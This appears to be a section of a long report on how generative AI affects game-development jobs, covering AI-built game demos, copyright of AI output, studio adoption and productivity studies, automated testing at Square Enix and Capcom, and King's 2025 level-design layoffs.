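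Researchers are also trying to automate playtesting. *3D GameDev Arena* (November 2026) has agents build 3D games from an empty folder and test them automatically. Median build times range from 2.6 to 7.9 hours. In *GameAnything* (November 2026), a critic gives feedback based on replays of the game, and the agent then has 60 minutes to revise it. A critic watching a replay might notice jerky scrolling or a floating eyeball. Judging whether a game is boring in its tenth hour will be harder, because a person or program has to play the first nine hours to get there.

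### Call of Duty and the other remakes of August 2026

Matt Shumer, an AI investor, posted an AI-generated shooter in October 2025 to show how good such games would become. PC Gamer's *Tech investor declares 'AI games are going to be amazing'* called it "god-awful". By the start of August 2026, Shumer had a playable shooter in the style of *Call of Duty*, named *Claude of Duty*. According to Kobsik's *Claude Opus 5 pushes prompt-to-game AI from rough color blocks* (2026), Claude Opus 5 wrote all of it as code, including the textures. Other people posted a kart racer, a submarine game with its own music and a copy of *Minecraft* with an endless world and 15 kinds of landscape.

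Kobsik reports that each of these came from a single prompt. Axios' *The video game industry's new cheat code* adds that many of the makers used the "Gauntlet Loop", a prompting method Shumer developed, and that getting anything that looks original can take many expensive turns. Neither gives working times or prices. The *Minecraft* copy used 25 million tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies charge for. METR's *Slay the Spire* run used 26 million tokens and cost about $20. Most of those tokens were cheap because the model was rereading text it had already processed. If the same was true of the *Minecraft* copy, it probably cost tens of dollars rather than thousands.

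The demos were also a favourable selection, because people post their best results and, as Kobsik points out, nobody controlled how many attempts each model had. Sweigart (2026) reports less flattering results in *Vibe Coded Games Experiments*. In July he had Claude Opus 4.8 make *Tetris*, *Asteroids* and other familiar games in several programming languages. Some worked decently and some failed altogether, and he would not have paid 99 cents for any of them. According to Axios, the August games were nowhere near as extensive as *Grand Theft Auto VI*.

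Axios also said that current models "can really only create remakes of games that already exist", because they build levels and maps from data such as videos of old games. If that were a firm limit, designers of original games would be much safer than people who work on sequels and licensed titles.

The August demos are weak evidence that AI can only remake known games, because their makers asked for remakes. Phaser's staff have watched people talk to game-making AI for years and report that nearly everyone starts with a game they know. The raccoon games were not copies of any particular game. Fable 5's version was mediocre, but many original games made by people are too.

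In August, Willison wrote that designing fun games was still a uniquely human trait. Two months later that claim was out of date. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and in *The October inflection point for vibe game development*, Willison (2026) reported that he had used it to make four games he enjoyed playing, without looking at the code. One of them, *Tree Appreciator*, has the player hunt for small differences between two generated trees. It came from one prompt and took the model 3 hours and 7 minutes. Another, the strategy game *Battle Drones*, became fun after he told Claude to "Make it a LOT more fun". By late October he thought the difficult part was coming up with a concept that was new and delightful.

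*Man creates playable 3D adventure game in just 24 hours using AI* (Edwards, 2026) describes *Sumiro*, an adventure in the style of Japanese ink painting with puzzles, enemies and climbing. Its developer, known as Shikhar, used Opus 5.5, two image generators, a 3D model generator and the ordinary modelling program Blender. *This game was made with AI in 30 minutes* (Dean, 2026) covers an experiment by Yuji Horii, the creator of the *Dragon Quest* series. A beginner would presumably get less done in half an hour than someone with Horii's experience.

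The remaining part of Axios's claim is that AI-made games belong to familiar types. *Tree Appreciator* is a spot-the-difference puzzle, and Willison compares *Battle Drones* to *Command & Conquer*. Most games that people make belong to familiar types too, and replacement-level games do so almost by definition. Willison is also giving his opinion of his own free browser games, which is far from showing that strangers would pay $40 for one. But a publisher of cheap licensed games doesn't need a new and delightful concept, because the licence supplies the concept.

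### Who may sell a copy

If anyone can rebuild a known game for $20, copyright determines who can make money from it. American copyright covers a game's particular pictures, characters, music, text and code, but not ideas, systems or methods of operation, so anyone can generally use the game's rules. In 2012 a federal court ruled against Xio Interactive, which had made a copy of *Tetris* for the iPhone. Xio was entitled to make a game about fitting falling blocks together, but it had also copied the look of the pieces and the dimensions of the board. Trademark law protects names, and a patent can occasionally protect a rule for a limited time.

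Copyright lets a stranger sell a space shooter with an upgrade meter like that of *Gradius*, but not with the original's ship, bosses and title. This holds whether a person or a model did the copying. Awiszus and colleagues did not release their copy of *SuperHotRoids* because they considered it a derivative of the original. They also observed that this kind of copying threatens lone developers most, since their games are small enough to reproduce in an afternoon. Copyright gives little help to the maker of a small game whose main attraction is a clever rule, because a rival can take the rule and have a model draw new pictures.

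Agents can also copy a game from the program itself, by turning the finished game back into readable source code and adapting it to run somewhere else, such as in a browser. Parker (2026), in *AI Vibe-Coding Just Hit The Video Game Industry Like An Avalanche*, links a sudden increase in these conversions to the release of Opus 5.5. The conversions reuse the original's code and usually its artwork, and publishers have sent many takedown notices in response. Luke Dicken, who led AI research at Take-Two until April 2026, told Parker that publishers might turn to more intrusive copy protection and to streaming, where the player never receives the program. He also thought that AI companies were selling their models below cost, and that this made the problem look larger than it would be later.

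Copyright law treats the models' output differently from the games they imitate. In the United States, only a human can be an author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a case about a picture whose owner had named a machine as its sole creator. The US Copyright Office said in January 2025 that prompts alone do not normally give a person enough control over the result to count as its author. People can still own what they add, such as their own drawings and text, creative changes to the output, and the way they select and arrange the parts.

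This puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Someone who generates an original game from one prompt may own very little of it, and a competitor could probably copy most of it without permission. Adapting a finished game doesn't take long either. Willison released *Battle Drones* under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, and within a day another programmer had released a French steampunk version with new models and an animated introduction (Willison, *30 posts tagged “game-design”*, 2026). Without human authorship, a maker who objected to such a version would have trouble stopping it.

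A famous character that people drew years ago stays protected when it appears in an AI-made game. Anyone may be free to copy the generated rocks and trees around it, but only the character's owner can sell the game as a whole. So the law leaves the rights holder in the best position to collect the savings from cheap production.

The rule on human authorship also gives companies a reason to keep some artists. A hero generated entirely from a prompt might belong to nobody, so a company that hopes to license a character for decades will want a person to have drawn it. This protects the work of designing a few leading characters, but it does little for the people who model crates and scenery, which are rarely licensed.

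### Games that players make for themselves

Some products let people make games without a publisher or studio. In December 2025 YouTube began testing Playables Builder, which lets selected video makers turn a short prompt into a small game that runs on the site. It uses Google's Gemini 3 model and requires no programming. The results are closer to the Dagstuhl games than to anything a publisher would sell.

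Playables Builder and coding agents produce a program, whereas Google's Genie generates each image as the player moves, much as a video generator would. Kobsik explains that the result exists only as a stream of images, so there is nothing to edit or reuse afterwards. A studio that wants to move one door in a Genie world can't open a file and do it, which makes Genie hard to use for a game that has to pass ten rounds of approval by a rights holder. This matters less to someone who wants to explore an invented place for a minute, which was the limit when Google released Project Genie.

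Spawn, an online game, lets players change its world from inside the game. Willison asked its built-in agent for a castle and then a dragon, and a few minutes later he was playing on his phone, riding the dragon around the castle. Agents also develop Spawn itself, reading error reports, changing the live program and releasing new versions every hour. Jacob Sansbury, who described the operation, says the company spends more than $3 million a month on AI, 30 times what it spends on staff.

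## Programmers and testers in studios that have adopted AI

Agents do much of the development work on Spawn, but most people in the industry work at studios that formed their working habits before AI tools existed. AI is common there too. TweakTown (2026) reports that almost 86 percent of Japanese game developers now use generative AI, citing a survey presented at this year's Tokyo Game Show. Ahmed (2026), a games industry veteran at the Wharton business school, studied what the tools had changed in *Beyond Copy-and-Paste*. Ahmed drew on 20 interviews with people at large, mid-size and independent studios in the United States and the EU, all of which already used AI to some extent.

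### Why early use changed little

Every established studio in the sample began by buying a secure chatbot and offering it to employees, usually without training. Some made employees explain why they needed it. Ahmed calls this stage copy-and-paste AI because employees pasted questions into the chat window and copied the answers into their work. They liked the chatbot for drafts, meeting notes and emails. But it kept nothing from one conversation to the next, and work still went through the same teams in the same order, so the time one team saved could be lost waiting for the next team.

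Managers then tried to automate whole processes, but these depended on what Ahmed calls tacit knowledge, the unwritten rules for how the work really got done. Somebody first had to collect those rules from several teams, and the people who knew them had a reason to keep quiet, since an employee who alone understands a process is hard to replace. Programmers objected less than artists did. AI companies had concentrated on coding, so the tools worked well for programmers early on. Programmers were also used to turning vague practices into exact instructions, a habit that makes their own work easier to hand over to AI.

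More progress came when individuals used AI to do another team's work. A product manager who needed figures from a messy database described its oddities in a file for the model and added to the file after every mistake. Over several months, the share of failed queries fell from 70–80% to about 5%. An artist with no coding experience began to write code, and an engineer made 30 icons in a day instead of waiting weeks for a contractor.

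In these cases, the tool replaces the work of someone other than the person using it. Other departments send programmers many small requests for scripts and reports, and some of those requests will stop. Ahmed points out that much of this work had been too minor for anyone to get round to, so nobody lost it. But the studio would otherwise have paid somebody to draw the icons.

Only three of the 20 studios used AI across the whole team, and all three had planned to since they opened. They kept their designs and procedures in plain text files that a model could read and sometimes update. One had just five technical staff, all generalists who moved between design, programming and testing without handing work between departments. The head of a start-up told Ahmed that two executives there were doing work that they would have hired employees or contractors to do two years earlier. Layoff counts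 don't include this kind of displacement, because nobody ever held the jobs.

### What the tenfold claim rests on

The summary on Wharton's website opens by claiming that studios designed around AI are outpacing others by about ten times. In the full report, Ahmed mentions a tenfold increase in production speed only when speculating about the studio of the future. The evidence for current speed-ups consists of four comparisons. The figure for the last, the financial model, appears only in the website summary.

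| Task | Before | With AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical slice, a short but complete sample of the game | 4 months | 4 weeks | 4× |
| 30 icons | Weeks | Same day | 10–20× |
| Getting new code through testing | Weeks | 1 day | 5–10× |
| Updating a financial model | 2–3 days | On demand | About 15× |

The vertical slice is the only item that needs most of the trades in a studio, and it was finished four times faster, not ten. That figure relies on one executive's estimate of how long the work would normally have taken. Ahmed lists the icons and the financial model among the examples from established studios, so they provide little evidence about the advantage of building a studio around AI.

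The times in the table include waiting as well as work. The finance department used to wait two or three days, partly because the analysts who had the data lived in another time zone. Removing that delay saves a lot of calendar time but few paid hours, so these speed-ups can't go into the formula for break-even growth without adjustment.

The sample also leaves out studios that had rejected AI, and start-ups that had tried it and gone bankrupt were unlikely to give interviews. The roles Ahmed lists include several kinds of executive but no testers. The three studios built around AI were small and still working out how to organise themselves, and the report does not show that their games sold.

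A technical manager at a large studio said that AI had not led to any staff cuts there, and could imagine a future in which nobody lost their job. The manager gave the example of a famous series with a thousand people making ten maps per game, whose owner would like a hundred maps. That tenfold increase would be enough to cover a break-even growth of 10. A successful game with a loyal audience can produce this kind of demand. Ahmed cites an estimate that 72% of playing time on PC, PlayStation and Xbox goes to games at least six years old, and their owners have good reason to keep adding to them.

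### A company that doubled its programmers' output

Better measurements of programmers' work come from outside games. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that makes customer-support software for other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for review before they go into the product.

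The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this increase was due to AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. The gain was about 12% at first and grew with use.

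The rest of the doubling happened to all developers at once, and the data can't show whether AI caused it, so the researchers estimate the total effect as a factor of about 1.5 to 2.1. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because two other statistical methods put the average effect of adoption at 14% and 18%, though He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

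The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes later reversed did not rise, and junior and senior engineers gained by similar amounts. The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times while the number per developer doubled, so the number of people submitting code must have grown by about half. Some of the additional people were probably managers who had gone back to programming. The company found plenty of use for the extra code, which would be harder for a publisher that has ordered one licensed game by a fixed date.

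Human review did not keep up with the additional code. The number of people reviewing code grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. By the end, automated reviewers looked at 84% of pull requests. The drop in human review makes the steady rate of reversals less reassuring, because mistakes that go unnoticed don't get reversed.

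### Where the gain gets lost

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows the work further, until people can use it. The study covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from code completion to agents that work alone.

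| What the researchers counted | Output with AI (without AI = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits, the usual measure of coding activity, rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work needed to turn commits into releases, such as reviewing changes and preparing the release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and this human work, where zero would mean that neither could replace the other.

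A simplified version with one stage and invented equal weights shows how strong this limit is. If *X* is the amount of code and *H* the human effort that follows, the output is

*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)⁻¹ᐟ³

The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. When *X* and *H* are both 1, *Y* is also 1. Doubling the code raises *Y* to 1.21, and an unlimited amount raises it only to 1.26, because *H* stays at 1.

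The bottleneck protects the jobs of the people who work in it, but not necessarily those of the programmers who supply it with code. Suppose an employer cares only about the number of releases, and each release needs as many commits as before. If a commit takes 1/2.8 of the time it used to, 30% more releases need only 1.3/2.8, or 46%, of the former coding hours. In practice the developers wrote many more commits per release, and some of these presumably improved the software. An employer who doesn't value those improvements could save money by employing fewer programmers.

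Another bottleneck comes after release. Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps have appeared in the Apple, Google and Chrome stores since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the stores. Either the additional apps were poor or customers didn't find them, and the data can't show which.

In games, even more has to happen between the code and the release. If a programmer finishes the combat system in half the time, the studio still needs animations, sounds and levels before it can sell the game. At large studios, faster programming may therefore first reduce the programming budget, with little change to the release date.

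### Which programming is easier to hand over

Neither study separates the kinds of programming that a game studio would distinguish. The closest evidence is He and colleagues' comparison of old and new code. AI raised output by 44% in codebases started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The newer code also used more modern languages, so age may not explain the difference.

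Routine gameplay code probably resembles the newer code. An agent that writes a door script can open the door in a test scene, look at the result and correct any mistakes. In-house tools are easier still, because only colleagues use them, so faults don't reach players.

Ports, which are versions of a finished game for other machines, can be compared with the working original, and the recent wave of unauthorised browser conversions suggests that agents are already good at making them. One of Ahmed's studios used generative AI for a related task, converting old graphics files to a new format. Conventional programs had converted half of the files and failed on the rest, which the AI converted after experts had set it up.

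Engine code is more like the older code, since an engine can be many years old and every other part of the game depends on it. Networking adds faults that are hard to reproduce. In an online shooter, a bug may appear only when messages from two players arrive in an unlucky order, so an agent can run a test a hundred times without seeing it.

Performance specialists may lose their protection from AI before network programmers do, even though their work looks equally difficult. A game that shows 60 frames a second has less than 17 milliseconds to prepare each one, and every system competes for that time. But speed is easy to measure, so an agent can try fifty versions of the code overnight and keep the fastest one that still works.

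The data from He and colleagues end in April 2026, before Opus 5.5 and other models were released that autumn, so the gap between old and new code may have narrowed since. Contract studios also tend to use a commercial engine instead of writing their own. Most of the programming on a cheap licensed game is therefore gameplay code, tools and ports, which are the easiest kinds to hand over to AI.

### Testing at Square Enix and Capcom

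More code requires more testing, and some publishers want to automate most of it. Square Enix, the Japanese publisher of *Final Fantasy*, has set the most definite target. Its *Progress Report on the Medium-Term Business Plan* (November 2025) sets a goal of automating 70% of quality assurance (QA) and debugging tasks by the end of 2027. More than ten people from the company and a University of Tokyo laboratory are developing the technology. According to PC Gamer, the target would be hard to reach without laying off most of the testers.

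That depends on what the 70% refers to, which the company has not explained. If the tasks take up 70% of testers' hours, and checking the machine's findings takes a tenth of the original time, each round of testing needs 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 of the hours. Testing would then have to grow 2.5-fold to keep total hours the same. An increase like the 3.1-fold rise in pull requests at He's company would be more than enough, but only if the part of testing that needs people grew as fast as the rest. A studio could instead use the machines to test the additional changes. If the automated tasks are mostly short, 70% of the tasks could account for much less than 70% of the hours.

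The May 2026 edition of Square Enix's *Progress Report on the Medium-Term Business Plan* (2026) does not repeat the target. Its page on AI gives the example of a tool that helps with manga lettering. The project continued that summer, when the company showed an AI tester based on Google's Gemini. According to AUTOMATON's *Square Enix debuts AI-powered QA testing platform* (2026), the program analyses the screen to identify what is happening and operates the controller. The Japanese government is subsidising a Square Enix platform, very probably the same one, that is meant to automate everything from planning tests to finding graphical faults. With a year left to meet the target, the company has not said how much of its testing is automated.

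Capcom, the publisher of *Resident Evil*, already uses AI agents to test games at scale. Google Cloud's *How Capcom Is Leading the Way for Enterprise Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents that use past data to predict where a game is likely to break and send test bots there. Other agents inspect the picture and try to distinguish faults from deliberate effects, such as the darkness in a horror game. The agents work more than 30,000 hours a month, about as many as 190 full-time employees. Capcom probably would not have paid people for all those hours, so the figure does not measure lost jobs. Google sells the technology, and its account leaves out how many bugs the agents found and what happened to the human testers.

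Agents are also getting better at playing long games. On 2 December 2026, researchers led by Weihao Tan at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore announced Lumine 2, an agent that plays many games. Kaneko (2026), in *『サイバーパンク2077』を“24時間以内”にクリアする汎用ゲームAIが現れる*, reports that it finished the role-playing game *Cyberpunk 2077* within 24 hours, although its performance varied from game to game and it could be rather clumsy. Clumsiness is not much of a handicap for finding bugs, since many human players are clumsy too. An agent like this could play through a long game on its own, but testing would also require it to recognise when the game had become boring.

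Replaying the same sections after every change takes up much of a tester's time and is the easiest part of the job to automate. Reporting that a jump feels wrong or a joke is no longer funny is harder to automate, but studios may need fewer people for it, and they may also forget to do it. At an industry event in November 2026, the design consultant Tadhg Kelly mentioned a team whose agents did so much playtesting that nobody on the team had looked at the game (Feld, 2026, *Rod Humble and Luke Dicken size up AI’s real impact*).

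### How fast studios will change

People who know the industry disagree about how quickly AI will change game development. Fortune (2023) relayed a Bloomberg report that the head of a major Japanese studio was preparing for half of its programmers and designers to become unnecessary within five years, or by 2028. The AI researcher Julian Togelius expects much slower change. Quoted in NYU Tandon's *Why the Game Industry Is Insulated from a Potential AI Crash*, he says that even if AI development stopped today, people would need at least ten years, and probably twenty, to work out how best to use what already exists.

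The argument for a faster change is rising costs. Jade Raymond, who was lead producer on *Assassin's Creed*, said the biggest games had gone from 50 people working for two years to hundreds working for more than ten. Two hundred people working for ten years is 20 times as much labour as 50 people working for two. Raph Koster, a designer of online games, thought costs were rising too fast to be sustainable. He said developers hated AI, but "the money is still going to drive absolutely everybody to do it". Both spoke in a 2023 interview summarised in PC Gamer's *AI in big budget games is inevitable*.

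Togelius and Koster could both be right. Koster predicted that studios would adopt AI, which they have largely done, while Togelius is talking about learning to use it well. The Wharton interviews fit both views, since all 20 studios had the tools but only three had reorganised around them.

Kelly spoke at a debate about how quickly studios should adopt AI. Rod Humble, who has made games since 1990 and now runs Megastructure, described a workflow in which AI agents write features, many other agents test them and an automatic system publishes the result. He told developers not to work on the code themselves. But coding agents had worked full-time for six months to build the software that coordinates the agents, and he called it "the hardest thing I've ever done" and advised others not to try. Luke Dicken, formerly of Take-Two, said that studios were wasting money by chasing every new tool.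 He expected the industry to settle on a common set of tools within three to five years and recommended that studios finish games in the meantime.

Humble's experience supports Dicken's advice for a studio that has a game to finish. It is less useful for predicting how long programmers and testers will keep their jobs. Even if their employer is slow to adopt AI, it could lose its contracts to a new studio that has no old habits to change.

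According to Ahmed, such newcomers lack an audience, and he suggests that they look for partners who own well-known names. A rights holder that wants a cheap game could then partner with a five-person studio. The programmers and testers at the contract studio that used to get such orders would lose work to AI even if their own studio had never adopted it.

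## Level designers and copywriters at King

By 2019 King, the maker of *Candy Crush Saga*, was using automatic play to help decide how hard a level should be, whereas Square Enix and Capcom use it mainly to find faults. In July 2025 King announced that it would cut about 200 jobs, and some employees said that AI tools they had helped to build would replace them.

*Candy Crush Saga* is a free-to-play puzzle game in which players swap neighbouring candies to line up three or more of the same colour. It began with 65 levels and now has more than 22,000, according to Microsoft's *The Art & Science of Evergreen Games* (2026). Microsoft has owned King since 2023.

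### The cuts of July 2025

*King, Internal restructuring in Sweden* (2025), a factsheet from the EU agency Eurofound, records 200 planned job losses worldwide, about a tenth of the company's workforce, including 96 in Stockholm. A union representative said that about 80 employees had accepted voluntary buyouts.

Most information about who lost their jobs at King, and why, comes from anonymous staff. Staff quoted in mobilegamer.biz's *Laid off King staff set to be replaced by the AI tools* said King was cutting about half of the London team behind *Farm Heroes Saga*, some 50 people, and had told many level designers, user researchers and writers that their jobs were at risk. One employee said "most of level design has been wiped" after designers had spent months building tools to make levels faster. The same person said copywriters were losing their jobs to AI tools they had created themselves.

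Eurofound also reports that the cuts targeted the level design team that had worked on an AI tool. But its database draws on national media and company websites, so this may not be independent confirmation. King has not said how many level designers or copywriters left.

Management gave a different reason in an internal memo quoted by Insider Gaming. It promised fewer layers, fewer overlapping responsibilities and less time in meetings, and told staff that "King will be a smaller company". Two months earlier, Todd Green, who ran the *Candy Crush* franchise, had said that King was not using AI to replace workers (Parvini, 2025, *Candy Crush is using AI to help solve puzzles*).

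King first answered questions about the report in spring 2026. In mobilegamer.biz's *Candy Crush maker King on AI use, layoffs, workplace culture*, the interviewer asked Eva Ryott, the head of live operations, whether AI tools now ran processes that people used to run. Ryott replied "No, it's not accurate" and said AI was a supporting tool, with designers still in the loop. She declined to discuss whether AI was making up for 200 fewer staff. Her denial doesn't rule out job losses from AI, since a company can keep designers in the loop and still need fewer of them.

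Some staff accounts also suggest that AI doesn't fully explain the layoffs. In mobilegamer.biz's *Inside King*, a follow-up from August 2025, one person said it was as if King had sorted employees by salary and dismissed them from the top down, skipping those it trusted. King reportedly rehired some people within weeks. Microsoft wanted everyone to use AI daily, but another source said that few people used anything except ChatGPT and that King's own leaders were sceptical. King probably made the cuts mainly to save money, though the level tools may have influenced which teams it thought it could do without.

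King's Swedish staff have since gained some say in such decisions. *Candy Crush Developers Win Contract After Strike Threats* (Valentine, 2026) reports that King signed a collective agreement in September 2026, the day before a strike was due to start. From April 2027 the company must tell employees about reorganisations in good time. This would give staff earlier warning of cuts like those of 2025 but would not prevent such cuts.

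### How a level gets made

In 2016 a King designer listed the steps in making a level as concept, layout, creation, balancing and testing, according to PocketGamer.biz's *How King uses magic and data to find the fun*. Balancing means adjusting a level until it is about as hard as the designer intended. In *AI & Automation at King* (2019), Sahar Asadi, who now leads King's AI Labs, compared a week of human playtesting with a few minutes of simulation.

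The program that plays the levels learned to imitate ordinary players from records of real moves. It receives the board as a stack of more than 100 yes-or-no grids (one might mark every red candy) and estimates how likely a person would be to choose each possible swap of neighbouring cells, of which a full nine-by-nine board has 144. In GamesIndustry.biz's *How King is using AI to speed up development*, Asadi explains that the program looks for the most human move, which may not be the best one.

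King compares the program's success rate with that of real players on existing levels and uses the relationship to predict how hard a new level will be. In Kristensen's doctoral thesis, a playtesting agent could not predict the difficulty of new puzzle levels on its own, which shows why the comparison is necessary.

Playing a level thousands of times makes the effect of small changes measurable. Suppose players pass a level on 10% of attempts, and removing one obstacle would raise this to 12%. The typical random error in a measured pass rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the true rate and *n* is the number of attempts. With 20 attempts by human testers, the error is 6.7 percentage points, which is too large to detect a 2-point change reliably. With 10,000 attempts by a program, it is 0.3 points. The program can try many small changes and keep those that bring the level closer to its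 target, as long as it plays enough like a person.

King built a tool that does this. The designer sets the criteria, the program alters the level and returns the best versions, and the designer picks one. Asadi says in mobilegamer.biz's *How King balances human and AI-powered design in Candy Crush Saga* that designers can also mark a suggestion as good or bad and explain why, and that the system learns from their answers. This feedback gradually makes the tool less dependent on designers' corrections.

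Layouts were harder to automate. In *Capturing Local and Global Patterns in Procedural Content Generation via Machine Learning*, Volz, Justesen and colleagues (2020) trained several models on 504 *Candy Crush* levels. One model filled each cell based on the contents of its neighbours. Most real levels are symmetrical, so its boards looked chaotic, but they improved when the model also used the mirrored cells. The researchers then showed levels to 60 King employees, 14 of whom worked in level design. In side-by-side comparisons, most still picked the generated level as the less authentic one. *Procedural Content Generation Like an Artificial Intelligence in a Candy Store* reports that the most convincing generated level fooled 47% of them.

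Those models were far weaker than today's. By January 2026 King was using AI to draft levels, product manager John Davies said in PocketGamer.biz's *Crafting Candy Crush's difficulty*. King still releases finished levels in stages and checks how often people pass them, how often the game has to reshuffle the board, and how many players leave.

### Telling a hard level from a dull one

Revenue, the most obvious way to score a level, turned out to be misleading. King originally intended level 65 as the end of the game and made it too hard. It earned more than any other level but also drove away the most players, according to mobilegamer.biz's *How King defines a 'good' Candy Crush Saga level*, a report on a 2024 talk by two of the company's data specialists. In King's A/B tests, which gave different groups of players different versions, harder versions led to more purchases at first, while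 easier ones kept people playing longer.

The result of such a test can depend on how long it runs. Suppose 100,000 players reach a hard version, where 5% pay $1 for help and 20% give up the game. Another 100,000 reach an easier version, where 3% pay $1 and 10% give up. After the first week, the hard version is $2,000 ahead but has lost 10,000 more players. If those players would each have spent more than 20 cents over the following months, the easier version earns more.

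Counting how many players quit is misleading too, because people quit both hard levels and dull ones. King therefore combines the time it takes to pass a level with the time players spend on it before abandoning it. A simplified model, which is not King's own formula, shows what this adds. If the chances of passing and of giving up stay the same from minute to minute, the share of players who quit is

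*P*/(*P* + *A*)

Here *P* is the average time players would need to pass if nobody gave up, and *A* is the average time they would keep trying if nobody passed.

| Level | *P* | *A* | Share who quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard and dull | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 67% |
| Hard and fun | 10 minutes | 40 minutes | 20% |
| Easy and dull | 2 minutes | 8 minutes | 20% |

The hard, fun level and the easy, dull one lose the same share of players, but people are willing to spend five times as long on the fun one. King used its measures to find the 100 least fun levels in the game. The speakers said that fixing them raised engagement considerably.

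Level design is so exposed because a level fits on one small board, the game needs thousands of them, and each change gets a score from a program within minutes and from real players soon after. Together, these conditions let a machine improve a level without understanding why it is fun. It can produce many versions and keep the one with the best score.

King might be able to test short texts such as hints in much the same way, by showing two versions to different players and seeing which group gets further. It is unclear whether King's writing tools do this, and a language model can easily draft hints without any score. The claim that such tools replaced the copywriters rests on the anonymous accounts.

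### Why the extra levels did not save the jobs

King did have a use for more design work. Green told Parvini that the team could go from working on several hundred levels a week to improving thousands. At 300 levels a week, revising all 22,000 would take 73 weeks, but at 2,000 a week it would take 11. Revising the same level every few months probably improves it less each time, so the demand for revisions is limited.

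The number of new levels per year has not risen sharply either. Volz and colleagues counted more than 6,000 levels in the game in 2020, and it had more than 18,700 in May 2025, so King had been adding about 2,500 a year. In spring 2026 Ryott put the total at 21,000 and Microsoft put it at more than 22,000. That means King added roughly 2,300 to 3,300 levels in about a year, much of it after the cuts. These are round numbers, and designers may have finished some of the levels before they left, but the company seems to have kept up its pace with a smaller staff.

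In 2024 Asadi said that the playtesting program had cut manual tweaks by 95% and made tweaking 50% faster overall. The speedup is smaller than the cut in manual tweaks, presumably because people still have to set the criteria and review the results. If "50% faster" means that tweaking takes half as long, designers would have to tweak twice as many levels to spend the same number of hours on it. If it means 1.5 times as many levels per hour, they would have to tweak 1.5 times as many. The output of new levels has grown by about a third at most, which is too little in either case. Revisions of old levels may have grown by more, so this doesn't prove that designers' total hours fell.

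Asadi called the tweaking mundane and said the program gave designers more time for creative work. GamesIndustry.biz pointed out that studios often give such tasks to beginners, who learn how a game works by doing them. Experienced designers may be glad to be rid of the tweaking, but it is harder for beginners to gain experience if nobody hires them to do it.

### New rules and longer games

In 2025 King added a rule that rival puzzle games already had, under which four matching candies in a square produce a fish that helps the player. According to Microsoft, King first had to spend two years reworking the old code. The rule also changed the difficulty of some 18,000 existing levels, and rebalancing them took around 60,000 adjustments. At 15 minutes each, these would have taken one designer 15,000 hours, or more than eight years of work, but King automated much of the rebalancing.

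The rule was harder to test than a level. King usually releases a rough version of a feature and improves it along the way, but Ryott said this doesn't work for such a large change. Players complained that the fish went for the wrong targets, and called the fish drunk. A program that imitates people is also of limited use at this stage, because nobody has played with the new rule, so there are no moves to imitate.

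King's researchers have worked on that last problem. In *Use All Your Skills, Not Only The Most Popular Ones*, Lorenzo, Asadi and colleagues trained a program to play *Candy Crush Friends Saga* by trial and error. They rewarded it only for making special candies, and on three test levels it won about as often as a program rewarded for progress towards the level's goal. If such programs can learn a new rule without human examples, designers will get faster feedback on rules as well.

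For now, inventing rules is less exposed to AI than tuning levels, but it employs few people. Davies told PocketGamer.biz that King adds a new kind of obstacle only when the existing ones can't support the levels designers want to make, and that it spends some years mostly refining existing features. A handful of designers could invent all the rules the game needs, and each new rule may require thousands of adjustments that a machine would make.

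Feedback is even slower for a long single-player game. Its designers may work for four years before the public plays it, and then they get one set of reviews and sales figures for thousands of decisions. They can't learn from those figures whether the third chapter should have been shorter. The team may not even agree on whether that chapter should be frightening or sad, and they can't resolve that disagreement by measuring how many players pass it.

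Parts of such a game can still be scored, for example by how often testers die in each fight. *Beyond Asking* (2026) describes a system that generates levels to suit a player's skill at dodging and fighting. On its difficulty scale, a standard level is 0.5, a novice gets a level of about 0.13 and an expert gets one of about 0.57. The researchers check the match by how the level plays, rather than relying on the generator's own assessment. A designer who spends most of the week adjusting fights is therefore more exposed than one who decides what the story is about, even if both work on the same game.

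### What retention leaves out

Retention, the share of players who keep playing, is at best a rough guide to whether a game is good, because people can keep playing out of habit. According to King's data, players found the harder, more puzzle-like levels the least engaging. A designer might consider one of these levels the cleverest in the game, but a team relying on the score would try to fix it.

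Other research shows how much a poorly chosen score can mislead. *From Frustration to Fun* (2025) compared several ways of adapting a puzzle game to its players. The version that considered only completion time gave people easier puzzles, which they solved quickly, but they rated that version lowest. They gave the highest ratings to the version that used more information about each player. *Predicting Game Engagement and Difficulty Using AI Players* (2021) builds on a method that measures engagement by how many players quit a level or stay away for a long time. That method would count a game as highly engaging even if people regretted playing it but couldn't stop.

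King's own staff accept part of the objection. Asadi said mathematics could never explain what fun is, and Davies said the bots predict pass rates well but don't always capture how a level feels. Both concluded that the company still needs designers.

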